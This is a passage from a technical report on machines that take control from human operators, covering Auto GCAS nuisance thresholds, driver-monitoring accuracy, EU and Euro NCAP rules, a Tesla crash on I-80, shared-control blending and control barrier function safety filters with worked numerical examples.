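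Auto GCAS puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities because pilots can turn the system off, and then it prevents nothing. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots soon learned to "tune out" earlier systems or switch them off because of frequent nuisance warnings. The drawback of this ranking is that the system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when equipment it relies on has failed. The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm and failing to detect a person in the doorway matters much more.

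A nuisance activation of Auto GCAS is one that occurs before an alert pilot would have pulled up. To find out when that is, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety. The anxiety rating helped show whether a pilot had started sooner or later than intended, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

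The researchers scored each recovery by its "time available", meaning how much longer the pilot could have waited. A recovery with zero time available would just scrape the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget. The system's whole safety margin has to fit inside it, and Burns said that her team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remaining.

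Some accounts, including the magazine's, put the threshold at 1.5 seconds before impact, which would be far too late in a steep dive. A jet descending at 900 feet a second would have only 1,350 feet of height left, but a 5 g pull-up from a 55-degree dive at that speed needs more than 2,000 feet.

Lyons and colleagues found that pilots cared about how aggressive a recovery was as well as when it began. They wanted it to use much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. If a gentle recovery is enough to avoid the ground, the system could have waited longer and used a harder one. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) expresses this as a mathematical condition that at least one control must reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. Engineers can check this condition without a test pilot, but it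 doesn't measure whether a pilot would find the recovery annoying.

Light civil aircraft cannot copy the F-16's manoeuvre. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the US aviation regulator. Gravity takes up 1 g of any pull-up, so a 5 g pull leaves 4 g to bend the flight path upwards and a 2 g pull leaves only 1 g. From the same shallow dive at the same speed, the weaker pull-up would use about four times as much height. Light aircraft's lower speed helps, and the study's flight tests suggested that having several escape paths also reduces the need for a hard pull. Such a system can wait until only one path still works, and then use it.

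Automatic recovery systems can also activate earlier in civil aircraft without causing as many nuisance activations, because civil pilots rarely have a reason to fly at a mountainside. US Air Force test teams treat a dive as routine if it leaves more than 8 seconds to react, and as high risk if it leaves less than 2.5. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a trusted automatic recovery system. LeClair and colleagues consider activation with 4 to 10 seconds remaining acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot, though they base this on limited flight testing. They propose a goal of no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. For continuous flight at the lowest permitted heights over mountains, they would tolerate up to one every ten hours.

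A nuisance activation happens when a system is working as designed but acts too early for predictable reasons. An erroneous activation has no obvious reason or comes from a fault, such as a serious mistake in the terrain database, and can create a danger of collision where there was none. Adjusting when the system acts reduces nuisance activations but does little about faults.

### How errors move the trigger earlier

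Engineers never know the last safe moment exactly. To be sure of acting before it, they have to assume the worst case for each estimate, which makes the system intervene earlier. If a car might decelerate at anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s² on a dry road, the system has to plan for 6. At 30 m/s, that means allowing 75 metres to stop instead of 56, so the system intervenes 0.6 seconds earlier than necessary when the brakes can manage 8.

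The trade-off between braking too early and braking too late is worse when the car cannot detect whether the road is wet. If the system always times its braking for a wet road, it will brake almost 2 seconds too early on every dry one. Timing it for a dry road means that, when the road is wet, the car will start braking 56 metres from the lorry and hit it at 21 m/s. Better sensing of grip would therefore reduce both premature braking and crashes.

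Skoog's flight tests of Auto GCAS measured how much error the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed, because the buffer has to cover their combined error. A coarse map may misplace a ridge, and a navigation error shifts all the terrain. Prediction adds another error that grows with the length of the simulated recovery, so it is larger for a jet that needs ten seconds to climb clear than for one that needs three.

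No reasonable buffer can compensate for a failed sensor. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a faulty navigation unit leads the system to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its own inputs and does not activate when it detects such a failure. The pilot then loses the system's protection, but this follows the rule that doing no harm comes first.

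### Why traffic is harder to predict than terrain

Unlike terrain, other aircraft and road users move, and they may react to what the machine does. The Air Force faced this problem when it extended the F-16's protection to mid-air collisions. Pulling up might steer a jet into the aircraft it was meant to avoid, so the newer system chooses among nine manoeuvres. The aircraft also exchange data continuously by radio to coordinate their manoeuvres, according to Burns, but a car cannot coordinate with a cyclist in this way.

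Time to collision can also be misleading in traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart. The gap is not closing, so time to collision is undefined. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the following driver brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the delay uses up 45 metres and they crash. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds uses up only 9 metres. To judge the danger before the front car brakes, the system has to account for possible braking as well as the cars' current motion.

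One way to handle uncertainty is to plan for the worst case. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that calculate every state the machine could reach and intervene unless the backup manoeuvre would work from all of them. This is workable when the uncertainty comes from a gust of wind, but it is harder with traffic on a two-lane road. An oncoming driver who accelerated sideways at 6 m/s² could cross a 2-metre gap in 0.8 seconds, and a car that guarded against this would intervene for almost every oncoming vehicle.

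The system therefore has to estimate what people are likely to do, often before they have decided. Consider a car in town at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and a pedestrian walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s. The car needs 12 metres to stop, plus 4 for the system's delay, so the system must decide to brake 1.2 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian on course for a collision would then still be nearly 2 metres from the car's path, perhaps on the pavement, where most people would stop. The risk might not reach the 95 per cent threshold in Huang and colleagues' example until the pedestrian had stepped into the road, when the car could no longer stop in time.

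## Judging whether the operator will act

To act in time, a takeover system usually has to decide before it is clear what the driver will do. It therefore needs an estimate of whether this particular driver is about to act, and a rule for how much uncertainty to accept.

### How likely the harm must be

Let p be the probability of harm without a takeover, B the harm that a takeover would avert, and C the harm that a needless takeover would do. With probability p, harm was coming and the takeover averts it, for an expected benefit of pB. With probability 1 − p the operator would have managed alone, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. The machine should take over when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

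p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a crash is 50 times as bad as a needless burst of braking, so that B = 50 and C = 1. The machine should brake once the probability of a crash exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If it has to steer, a needless swerve could put the car in someone else's path, so C might be 10 instead, which raises the threshold to 10/60, or about 17 per cent.

By this rule, the 95 per cent threshold in Huang and colleagues' example is hard to defend, because it would be right only if a needless takeover did 19 times as much harm as the crash. But a very low threshold also has a drawback. Of the interventions made at a probability of exactly 2 per cent, 49 in 50 are needless. Drivers may respond by switching the system off, so C must include the protection they lose as well as the jolt. B is smaller if the takeover might fail. If it works only half the time, B falls to 25 and the braking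 threshold rises to nearly 4 per cent.

The rule applies at the last safe moment, when the machine must act now or not at all.

In the rule, p is the chance that the hazard causes harm if nobody reacts, multiplied by the chance that the operator doesn't react. Suppose two drivers face the same lorry at the same distance, and the chance of harm if nobody reacts is 90 per cent. If an attentive driver fails to brake one time in 100, p is 0.9 per cent and the machine should wait. If a driver who has been looking at a phone fails one time in five, p is 18 per cent, far above the threshold for braking and just above the one for steering.

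### What the sensors measure

A camera facing the driver can track where the eyes point. When hair or glasses hide the eyes, the software can use the direction of the head instead, but this gives only a rough estimate of gaze, according to a study for the European Commission. The European car-rating programme Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes do. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver reading a phone held behind the steering wheel. Even perfect eye tracking can't show what the driver has noticed, since someone lost in thought may look straight at a lorry without registering it.

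Many systems measure eyelid closure with the eye aspect ratio, which is the height of the eye opening divided by its width and falls as the lids close. A long closure is strong evidence that the driver cannot see the road. Shorter closures are ambiguous, because looking down at the dashboard also lowers the lids and some people's eyes are naturally narrow.

Earlier systems judged drivers by their steering. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, the first in a production car was Volvo's, which used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position. Many later cars analysed the driver's steering for patterns typical of fatigue, often together with the time of day and the length of the journey. These methods need no camera in the cabin, but they work only while the driver is steering, because a car that steers itself can hold a steady path whether or not the person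 is awake.

A driver who presses a pedal is responding, but perhaps not enough. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied drivers taking control back from driver assistance, the reverse of the takeovers discussed in this report. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A guardian system that held back as soon as the driver touched a pedal would therefore often do so while the danger was still growing.

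A better test is whether the driver is braking as hard as the situation requires. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking based on looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. For a car 90 metres from a stationary lorry at 30 m/s, looming is 0.33 per second, and it grows as the gap shrinks. Drivers using an assistance system were more likely to step in when looming exceeded what the model predicted for a human driver. A guardian system could make the same comparison while a person drives, and treat unusually high looming as a sign that the person has not reacted.

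Bodily signals can reveal states that the face may not show. Brain waves are a more accurate measure than heart rate or breathing, but *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) describes recording them in cars as impractical because it is intrusive and movement disturbs the signal. Heart rate and breathing are easier to record. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario*, a 2025 review, describes a simulator experiment with 30 people in which software using these two signals sorted drivers into three levels of drowsiness with 91 per cent accuracy, and into five levels with 67 per cent accuracy. Engineers are also building sensors into the steering wheel, as in *Smart Steering Wheel Prototype for In-Vehicle Vital Sign Monitoring*, partly to detect medical emergencies.

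The remaining method is to prompt the driver and wait for a response, as the button in a British train cab does. A response shows that the driver is conscious and can act, which no camera can establish. But waiting for one takes time, and a response is little evidence of whether the driver has seen the hazard.

### Distraction, sleepiness and sudden illness

A distracted driver can recover at once. They are capable of driving but are looking at the wrong thing, so a chime may be enough.

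Sleepiness builds up over a journey and ends only with rest, so a driver who answers a warning may be dozing again a minute later. Drivers are also poor judges of their own sleepiness. In a US survey by the National Sleep Foundation, which Walford (2026) reports in *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds*, about 40 per cent of drivers did not recognise the most basic warning signs. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* points out that most methods detect drowsiness only after alertness has dropped markedly, although the slow onset should allow time to detect it earlier.

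A driver may fall ill without warning while the car is moving fast. *Factors Influencing Multi-vehicle Collisions Following Sudden Fatal Health Problems in Drivers*, a Japanese study based on police investigations, found that 37 per cent of the collisions happened at more than 40 km/h. Earlier research had suggested that most cars were moving slowly when the driver's heart stopped.

Some illness also shows no outward signs. In *Focal seizures during simulated driving*, Nilsson, Zelenika Zeba and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of ten people with frequent epileptic seizures as they drove in a simulator. They captured three definite seizures and one possible one, in three people, all lasting seconds. The researchers could not tell the seizures from ordinary driving by either the driving or the eye movements. The eye tracker failed for two of the three people, in one case because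 the person's eyes were too narrow while driving, so the researchers marked the eye movements by hand from video.

These seizures were mild, and it is unclear whether they impaired anyone's driving. A convulsion or a slumped body should be much easier to detect. Two of the three people noticed a seizure starting and pulled over, so Nilsson and colleagues suggested that safety systems could also accept a signal from the driver. A button for drivers who feel they are about to be ill would give the car information that its sensors lack.

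### How accurate the detectors are

Driver-monitoring cameras often perform well in small tests. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports 92 per cent accuracy with ten people in front of an ordinary webcam. The system gave false alarms in 6 per cent of instances, often when people looked down or covered part of their face, and missed about 3 per cent of drowsy episodes. These error rates are very high for a car. If the system made one check a minute, a 6 per cent rate would mean three or four false alarms an hour.

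Detecting an obvious movement is easier than recognising normal behaviour. The software in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection* (2026) detected all 27 glances in each direction away from the road and 24 of 27 cases of closed eyes, but recognised a normal forward-facing posture in only 20 of 27 cases. Drivers face forward most of the time, so errors in recognising that posture would matter most.

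Measured accuracy also depends on whether the test drivers appear in the training data. Many studies divide their video frame by frame, so pictures of the same person can appear in both the training set and the test set. The software may then learn the person's face instead of the signs of fatigue. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, avoided this by training on three drivers and testing on a fourth, repeating the process so that each driver was tested once. The best average accuracy was 58 per cent, compared with more than 90 in many earlier studies and about 53 for a program that always answers "drowsy".

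Results also varied greatly between people. One of the better methods detected 94 per cent of one driver's drowsy sequences and 56 per cent of another's. The study used only four drivers and a few simple measures of eye opening, so it does not show how well commercial systems work. But it gives good reason to distrust any accuracy figure from software that was trained on the test drivers' faces.

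*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* cautions that a detector trained on data from one experiment may not recognise drowsiness with a different cause.

### What EU rules and Euro NCAP require

Two EU rules require new cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers, but neither requires the car to take over. The drowsiness rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*, covers systems that infer fatigue from driving or steering patterns. Its annex requires a warning at level 8 or above on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where people are struggling to stay awake.

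The distraction rule took effect for new vehicle types in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who has looked at the lower part of the cabin for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. This area starts 30 degrees below eye level and by default excludes the windows, so the rule does not require a car to react when the driver is looking at a shopfront.

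The study for the Commission found that crash risk rises significantly when a glance lasts more than two seconds. By that measure, the warning comes late. At 30 m/s the car covers 105 metres in 3.5 seconds. An earlier warning would interrupt more drivers who were only adjusting the heating. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms, but its technical requirements set no numerical limit. Drivers may switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

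Euro NCAP asks for more, but its ratings are voluntary, as the European Transport Safety Council notes in *Euro NCAP* (2026). Alerts for drowsiness and distraction used to earn two points, but driver monitoring is worth 25 under the 2026 rules, according to Auto Express. The definitions below come from Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026).

| Driver state | Definition | Response besides a warning |
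|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | Earlier collision warning or braking, sometimes more lane support |
| Repeated glances | 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds | Same |
| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the Karolinska scale | Earlier collision warning or braking, and more lane support |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | Same, or the car keeps its lane and distance by itself |
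| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | Same as for microsleep |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or gaze not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | Automatic slowing to a stop or to below 10 km/h |

The protocol also awards points for detecting impairment by alcohol or drugs. Only the response to an unresponsive driver involves a full takeover, and it earns just 2 of the 25 points, so a car can score well without it.

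Euro NCAP is stricter than the EU about which drivers the system must work for. An EU spot check needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. Euro NCAP wants the system to work for drivers up to age 80, of every skin tone, with long beards or face masks, and with eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. If dark sunglasses or a hat stop the system from working, the car must inform the driver within ten seconds. Manufacturers supply most of the evidence, and the test laboratory checks a sample. Manufacturers must report the true positive rate, which is the share of real cases that the system catches, but this does not measure how often the system disturbs an attentive driver.

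### The sleeping driver on Interstate 80

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones at freeway speed and hit the back of an occupied patrol car on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, where the California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes after a fatal crash. Two officers inside the patrol car were seriously injured, and two standing behind it ran clear. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the driver, a 22-year-old man whom investigators found to be sober, told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Despite its name, the feature requires the driver to stay attentive.

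It is uncertain whether the feature was active. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* describes conflicting reports, one that investigators considered the car to be in that mode and another that its status was unknown. According to the article, a police spokesperson said evidence suggested the brakes came on one to two seconds before impact, but it is unclear who or what applied them. Stopping from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² takes nearly four seconds, so braking that late from that speed would have slowed the car only to between 14 and 22 m/s.

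If the driver's account is right, two of the car's safeguards failed. Driver monitoring did not wake him or stop the car in time, and the software that monitors the road did not respond soon enough to a closed lane with a vehicle standing in it. How serious the monitoring failure was depends on how long he had been asleep. Euro NCAP lets the emergency stop begin up to five seconds after a distinct warning phase starts. If that phase starts after the driver's eyes have been closed for six seconds, the car may travel for 11 seconds, or 330 metres at 30 m/s, before the stop begins. A car within those limits could still hit the patrol car if the driver dozed off just before the cones, but not if he had slept for a minute.

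In another reported case, a Tesla Cybertruck detected that its driver was unconscious on a freeway, slowed, switched on its hazard lights and pulled over, according to OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. Two incidents are too few to show how often the monitoring works.

### Why most alarms would be false

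Sudden incapacity is so rare that even an excellent detector's alarms will usually be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that incapacity strikes once in a million driving hours, and that the detector catches 99 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. It would then give about 100 false alarms for every real case it caught. Yet that false alarm rate is demanding, since someone who drives 500 hours a year would experience only one every 20 years on average.

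Over a million hours, the detector gives an average of 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms are correct. Even if incapacity always led to a crash, the chance of a crash after an alarm would be below the 2 per cent threshold for braking. The threshold for stopping a car on a motorway should be higher still, because stopping there is more dangerous than braking briefly.

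Now suppose the car warns the driver after each alarm, 99.9 per cent of alert drivers answer, and incapacitated drivers never do. Of the 100 false alarms, only 0.1 go unanswered, compared with all 0.99 true ones. About 91 per cent of unanswered alarms (0.99/1.09) are therefore true, which makes a takeover easy to justify. To reach the same figure without a warning, engineers would have to cut the detector's false alarms a thousandfold, to one in ten million hours.

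If one alarm in a hundred goes to a driver who cannot respond, and 99 per cent of alert drivers answer, an unanswered alarm correctly identifies an incapacitated driver only about half the time. If 95 per cent answer, it is right about one time in six. Drivers who have learned that nearly every alarm is false may stop responding. Some operators choose not to respond, as when a King Air landed automatically and reported its pilots incapacitated although they were conscious. A barely conscious person may also press a button by reflex, leading the system to judge them able to act when they are not.

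### Warning, escalating and taking over

Repeating a warning helps only if the second one can reach an operator who missed the first. A driver who didn't hear one chime over loud music probably won't hear another. A designer can therefore add a different kind of signal, such as a flashing light or a vibrating seat, and have the car slow down to give the driver more time to respond.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) treats this as a planning problem for a car that drives itself in its lane but may ask the person to drive. A neural network uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating and data from the car to predict whether the person would respond to such a request (96 per cent accuracy in tests), how quickly (93 per cent) and how well (83 per cent). The software uses these predictions and the car's speed to class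 the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.

A controller then chooses which alerts to give and whether to slow down. If the driver is still not attentive when a timer runs out, the controller may try another combination. Stopping is the last resort, because the car might have to stop in a motorway lane. Even with two alerts and two speeds, there are about 10¹⁴ possible controllers. Calinescu and colleagues search these for the best trade-offs between driver annoyance, progress and risk. They consider the network's errors acceptable because the car can keep itself safe throughout, which an ordinary car cannot do if its driver collapses.

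In an ordinary car, something has to keep the vehicle on the road while the warnings run. A car pointing one degree off course at 30 m/s drifts a metre sideways in about two seconds, so it makes sense for Euro NCAP to reward lane support that acts as soon as the driver's eyes have been closed for a second or two, well before the driver counts as unresponsive. Such a small intervention does little harm if the driver is awake, and it gives the system time to find out.

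When a crash is one second away, the system can't ask a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react whether they will act. It has to decide using the estimate of the driver it already has, so it must keep that estimate up to date while nothing is wrong. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, for example, once a driver has looked away from the road for a second, the collision warning, the automatic braking or both must trigger at least 0.2 seconds sooner than for an attentive driver. A car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres in 0.2 seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s² but starts 6 metres too late to stop, it hits the obstacle at nearly 10 m/s, or 35 km/h.

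## Choosing how the machine takes control

A system that has decided to intervene must still handle the operator's commands. It can discard them, average them with its own, push against them through the steering wheel, or follow them as far as is safe. The choice matters a great deal when the operator is awake and steering hard, perhaps in a sensible direction, but hardly at all when the operator is unconscious.

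### Switching to the backup manoeuvre

The simplest design disconnects the operator at the last safe moment and carries out the backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers have to verify only the backup and the software that triggers it. They need not repeat this work when a different person or system gives the ordinary commands, so the same software could protect an aircraft flown by a student pilot or an untested neural network.

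The drawback is that the takeover is abrupt, because by the last moment only a hard manoeuvre will work. The system also ignores the operator's input, even if it was partly right. It needs a rule for returning control, too. A car that starts full braking at the last safe moment has no distance to spare until it stops, so small sensor errors could make it release and reapply the brakes repeatedly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, says that safe switching needs enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control that prevent excessive switching. A car could, for example, keep braking until it has stopped or the obstacle has gone.

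### Averaging the two commands

Averaging avoids the jolt. The command that reaches the machine is

u = (1 − λ)u_h + λu_m

where u_h is the human's command, u_m is the machine's, and λ is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. Some designs fix the share and others vary it with the driver's state, according to Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of the field.

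Suppose a driver looks up from a phone, sees a stopped lorry ahead and jerks the wheel to the left just after the machine has begun to steer right. Either swerve would clear the lorry, but if the car averages the two, it drives straight into it. This can end in a crash even when the machine's steering gets most of the weight. If the car must move 2 metres sideways to clear the lorry, and driver and machine each steer for 3 metres in opposite directions, a machine with 80 per cent of the weight moves the car only 1.8 metres to the right. The car hits the lorry whenever the machine's share is between 17 and 83 per cent.

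Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, names a startled operator as one possible source of such conflicts and warns that it can be very hard to predict when averaging will fail. Averaging can fail when unsafe choices lie between the safe ones. When steering around an obstacle, for example, the average of going left and going right can lead straight into it. Braking does not have this problem, because the average of two sufficiently strong levels of braking is also strong enough.

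An obvious fix is a guard that ignores unsafe human commands. In Trautman's own driving example, a startled driver jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic, and a guard prevents the crash. This guard would not have helped with the lorry, where the driver's command was safe and only the average was dangerous. A guard therefore has to check the command that the machine will carry out. Guards can also be too strict. Trautman describes a driver merging into heavy traffic who has made eye contact with another driver and knows there will be room. The machine lacks this information and finds no safe route, so it overrides the driver and the car stays where it is.

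Trautman instead proposes predicting several things that the human, the machine and the surrounding traffic might each do, and choosing the most probable combination. In the lorry example, the machine could go left with the driver even if going right were slightly better. His examples are thought experiments, though, and the method can only be as good as its predictions of what people intend.

Other researchers keep the average but tie the weight to the danger. In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used more than 300 recorded avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers to estimate how close a car is to the point where no action can prevent a crash. The machine's weight is large only when the car is near that point and the driver's response is poor. In simulations where the driver model responded weakly,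 the car avoided the obstacle in 93.4 per cent of runs, compared with 83.7 and 89.2 per cent for two other learned methods. When the driver model responded well, all three methods always succeeded. Zhao and colleagues call avoiding the point where a crash is inevitable a hard constraint, but they enforce it with a large penalty during training, which makes the car less likely to reach that point but does not guarantee that it never will.

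Adaptive weighting can also fail when the machine's assistance is faulty. Some systems give the machine more or less control according to the pilot's workload, but faulty assistance changes the aircraft's path and therefore the pilot's workload. Uzun and Yildiz (2026) explain in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* that the weighting may then adjust to the fault instead of resisting it. They propose running a model of how the pilot would have flown unaided and limiting how far the assistance may move the aircraft from that path. This prevented the drift in simulations of an F-16 under four severe faults. The design's fallback is to switch the assistance off, which suits a capable pilot but would leave an unconscious one with no help.

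### Forces the driver can feel

With haptic guidance, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver is holding it, so the driver can feel which way the machine is steering. Wang and colleagues contrast this with steer-by-wire, in which a computer works out the angle the driver wants and sets the front wheels. The computer can mix in its own steering without the driver feeling a force.

On a shared wheel, the driver's force and the motor's force still add together, so if a startled driver pulls left while the motor pushes right, the car could again go straight on. But here the driver can feel the opposing force and give way, although that takes time and a frightened driver may just grip harder.

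*Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises several simulator and steering experiments. In one, by Mulder and Abbink (2011), drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact, and haptic guidance reduced the hit rate from 21.2 per cent to 15.2 per cent. In another, guidance raised the steering torque at the start of a lane change, but drivers kept their lane better than with manual steering and felt in control.

Designers also have to decide how strong the motor should be. A determined driver can overpower a weak motor and crash, but a motor that nobody can resist in effect switches control to the machine. Haptic guidance therefore works best for a distracted driver who still has a few seconds to respond.

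### The safe set and the safety value function

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the operator's command that keeps the machine safe. To build one, engineers need an exact definition of "safe". The *safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of available commands avoids failure for good, and the filter must act before the machine leaves it. A car that hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time is already outside the set.

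The *safety value function* measures how far inside the safe set the machine is. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and let g(x) be its margin at this instant, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is negative once the machine has failed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the machine will ever have from now on if it does the best it can. In symbols:

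V(x) = max over all strategies of (min over all future times of g)

The safe set is then every state x with V(x) ≥ 0. Engineers can work out V one step at a time from the equation

V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(x′)}

where x′ is the state that command u leads to a moment later. The smallest margin is either the one the machine has now or the best it can secure from the next state onwards, whichever is less. This calculation is a form of reachability analysis. For a car that can only brake, V is simply the gap that would remain after a full stop.

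### Control barrier functions

A system that has calculated V could do nothing until it falls to zero and then switch to the best available command. A *control barrier function* produces an earlier and gentler intervention. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at the boundary, and the filter lets h shrink only in proportion to how much is left:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ, measured per second, sets how quickly the machine may approach the boundary. The value h is allowed to fall quickly well inside the safe set, where it is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it, so it never becomes negative. At each moment the filter chooses the command u that minimizes ‖u − u_h‖² while obeying this rule. If the operator's command already obeys the rule, the filter doesn't change it.

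A measure of danger can serve as h only if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the rule. The distance to an obstacle doesn't work, because it shrinks at the car's current speed, which the pedals can't change instantly. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this, because braking then affects h at once. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers constraints that commands affect only indirectly, as well as limits on what brakes and motors can do.

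A filter can also find the smallest change to the user's command by brute force. The filter in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) simulated more than 10,000 possible paths at every step, 60 times a second for a race car. It discarded commands that led to unsafe states and chose the remaining one closest to the user's. In a study with 20 people, it made a simulated race car and a simulated balancing robot safer to operate. It did this without any information about where the users wanted to go, which is an advantage over assistants that must guess the driver's goal.

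### A car 60 metres from an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, and can brake at a = 8 m/s². Its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a) = 60 − 625/16 = 20.9 metres

Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance d shrinks at speed v, and v changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the barrier rule and solving for u gives

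u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is −1.3 m/s², so the car must brake at 1.3 m/s² or more. A driver already braking at 2 m/s² would notice nothing. With γ = 2 per second, the limit is +5.4 m/s², and the driver may still accelerate hard. A switching design does not intervene until h reaches zero.

If the driver holds a steady 25 m/s, the three designs first act at these points:

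| Design | Distance from obstacle | Time before the last safe moment | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, γ = 1 | 64 m | 1 s | Light braking that grows |
| Filter, γ = 2 | 52 m | 0.5 s | Light braking that grows |
| Switch | 39 m | None | Full braking at 8 m/s² |

At a steady speed, the filter starts 1/γ seconds before the last safe moment. If the driver in the first example keeps pressing the accelerator, the braking grows from 1.3 m/s² to 5.1 m/s² after one second and 6.5 m/s² after two. As long as h is positive, the braking never exceeds 8 m/s², so the brakes can deliver it.

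A small γ makes the intervention smoother but interrupts the driver sooner. None of the three designs accounts for steering, so all of them would interrupt a driver who intends to swerve at 30 metres. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) similarly compares three other methods by the states in which each leaves the operator's command unchanged.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that h stays positive applies to a mathematical model of the car, so the guarantee may fail if the real car differs from the model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The true margin is then 60 − 625/8 = −18 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time. A filter with γ = 2 that assumes dry-road braking would still let the driver accelerate. Engineers can restore the guarantee by assuming the weakest likely braking, but the filter then acts earlier on dry roads.

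At this speed, every 0.3 seconds of delay also reduces the margin by 7.5 metres. *Physical AI* lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: recent measurements with justified limits on their error, corrective commands that the machine can carry out, and a fallback in case the calculation fails. The machine must also be inside the safe set when the filter starts, because a filter can't prevent a crash that is already inevitable.

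The guarantee is also limited to the failures that designers included in g. A filter that measures only the distance to the obstacle ahead could brake hard with a lorry close behind and still meet the guarantee.

### The Guardrails flight tests

Singletary and colleagues combined averaging with the idea of a safe set in a system called Guardrails. They flew it five times on a modified F-16, the X-62 VISTA, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. Singletary heads 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software for robots.

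Guardrails repeatedly simulates its backup manoeuvre from the jet's current state. The margin h is the smallest margin that the simulated jet would have on the way to a safe condition. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup, giving the backup the weight

λ = e^(−βh)

when h is positive, and 1 otherwise. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. The constant β sets how near the limit the backup begins to matter. In the car example, with an invented β of 0.1 per metre and full braking as the backup, λ would be 12 per cent at a margin of 20.9 metres. A driver holding a steady speed would feel braking of about 1 m/s². At a margin of 7 metres, the weight would be 50 per cent.

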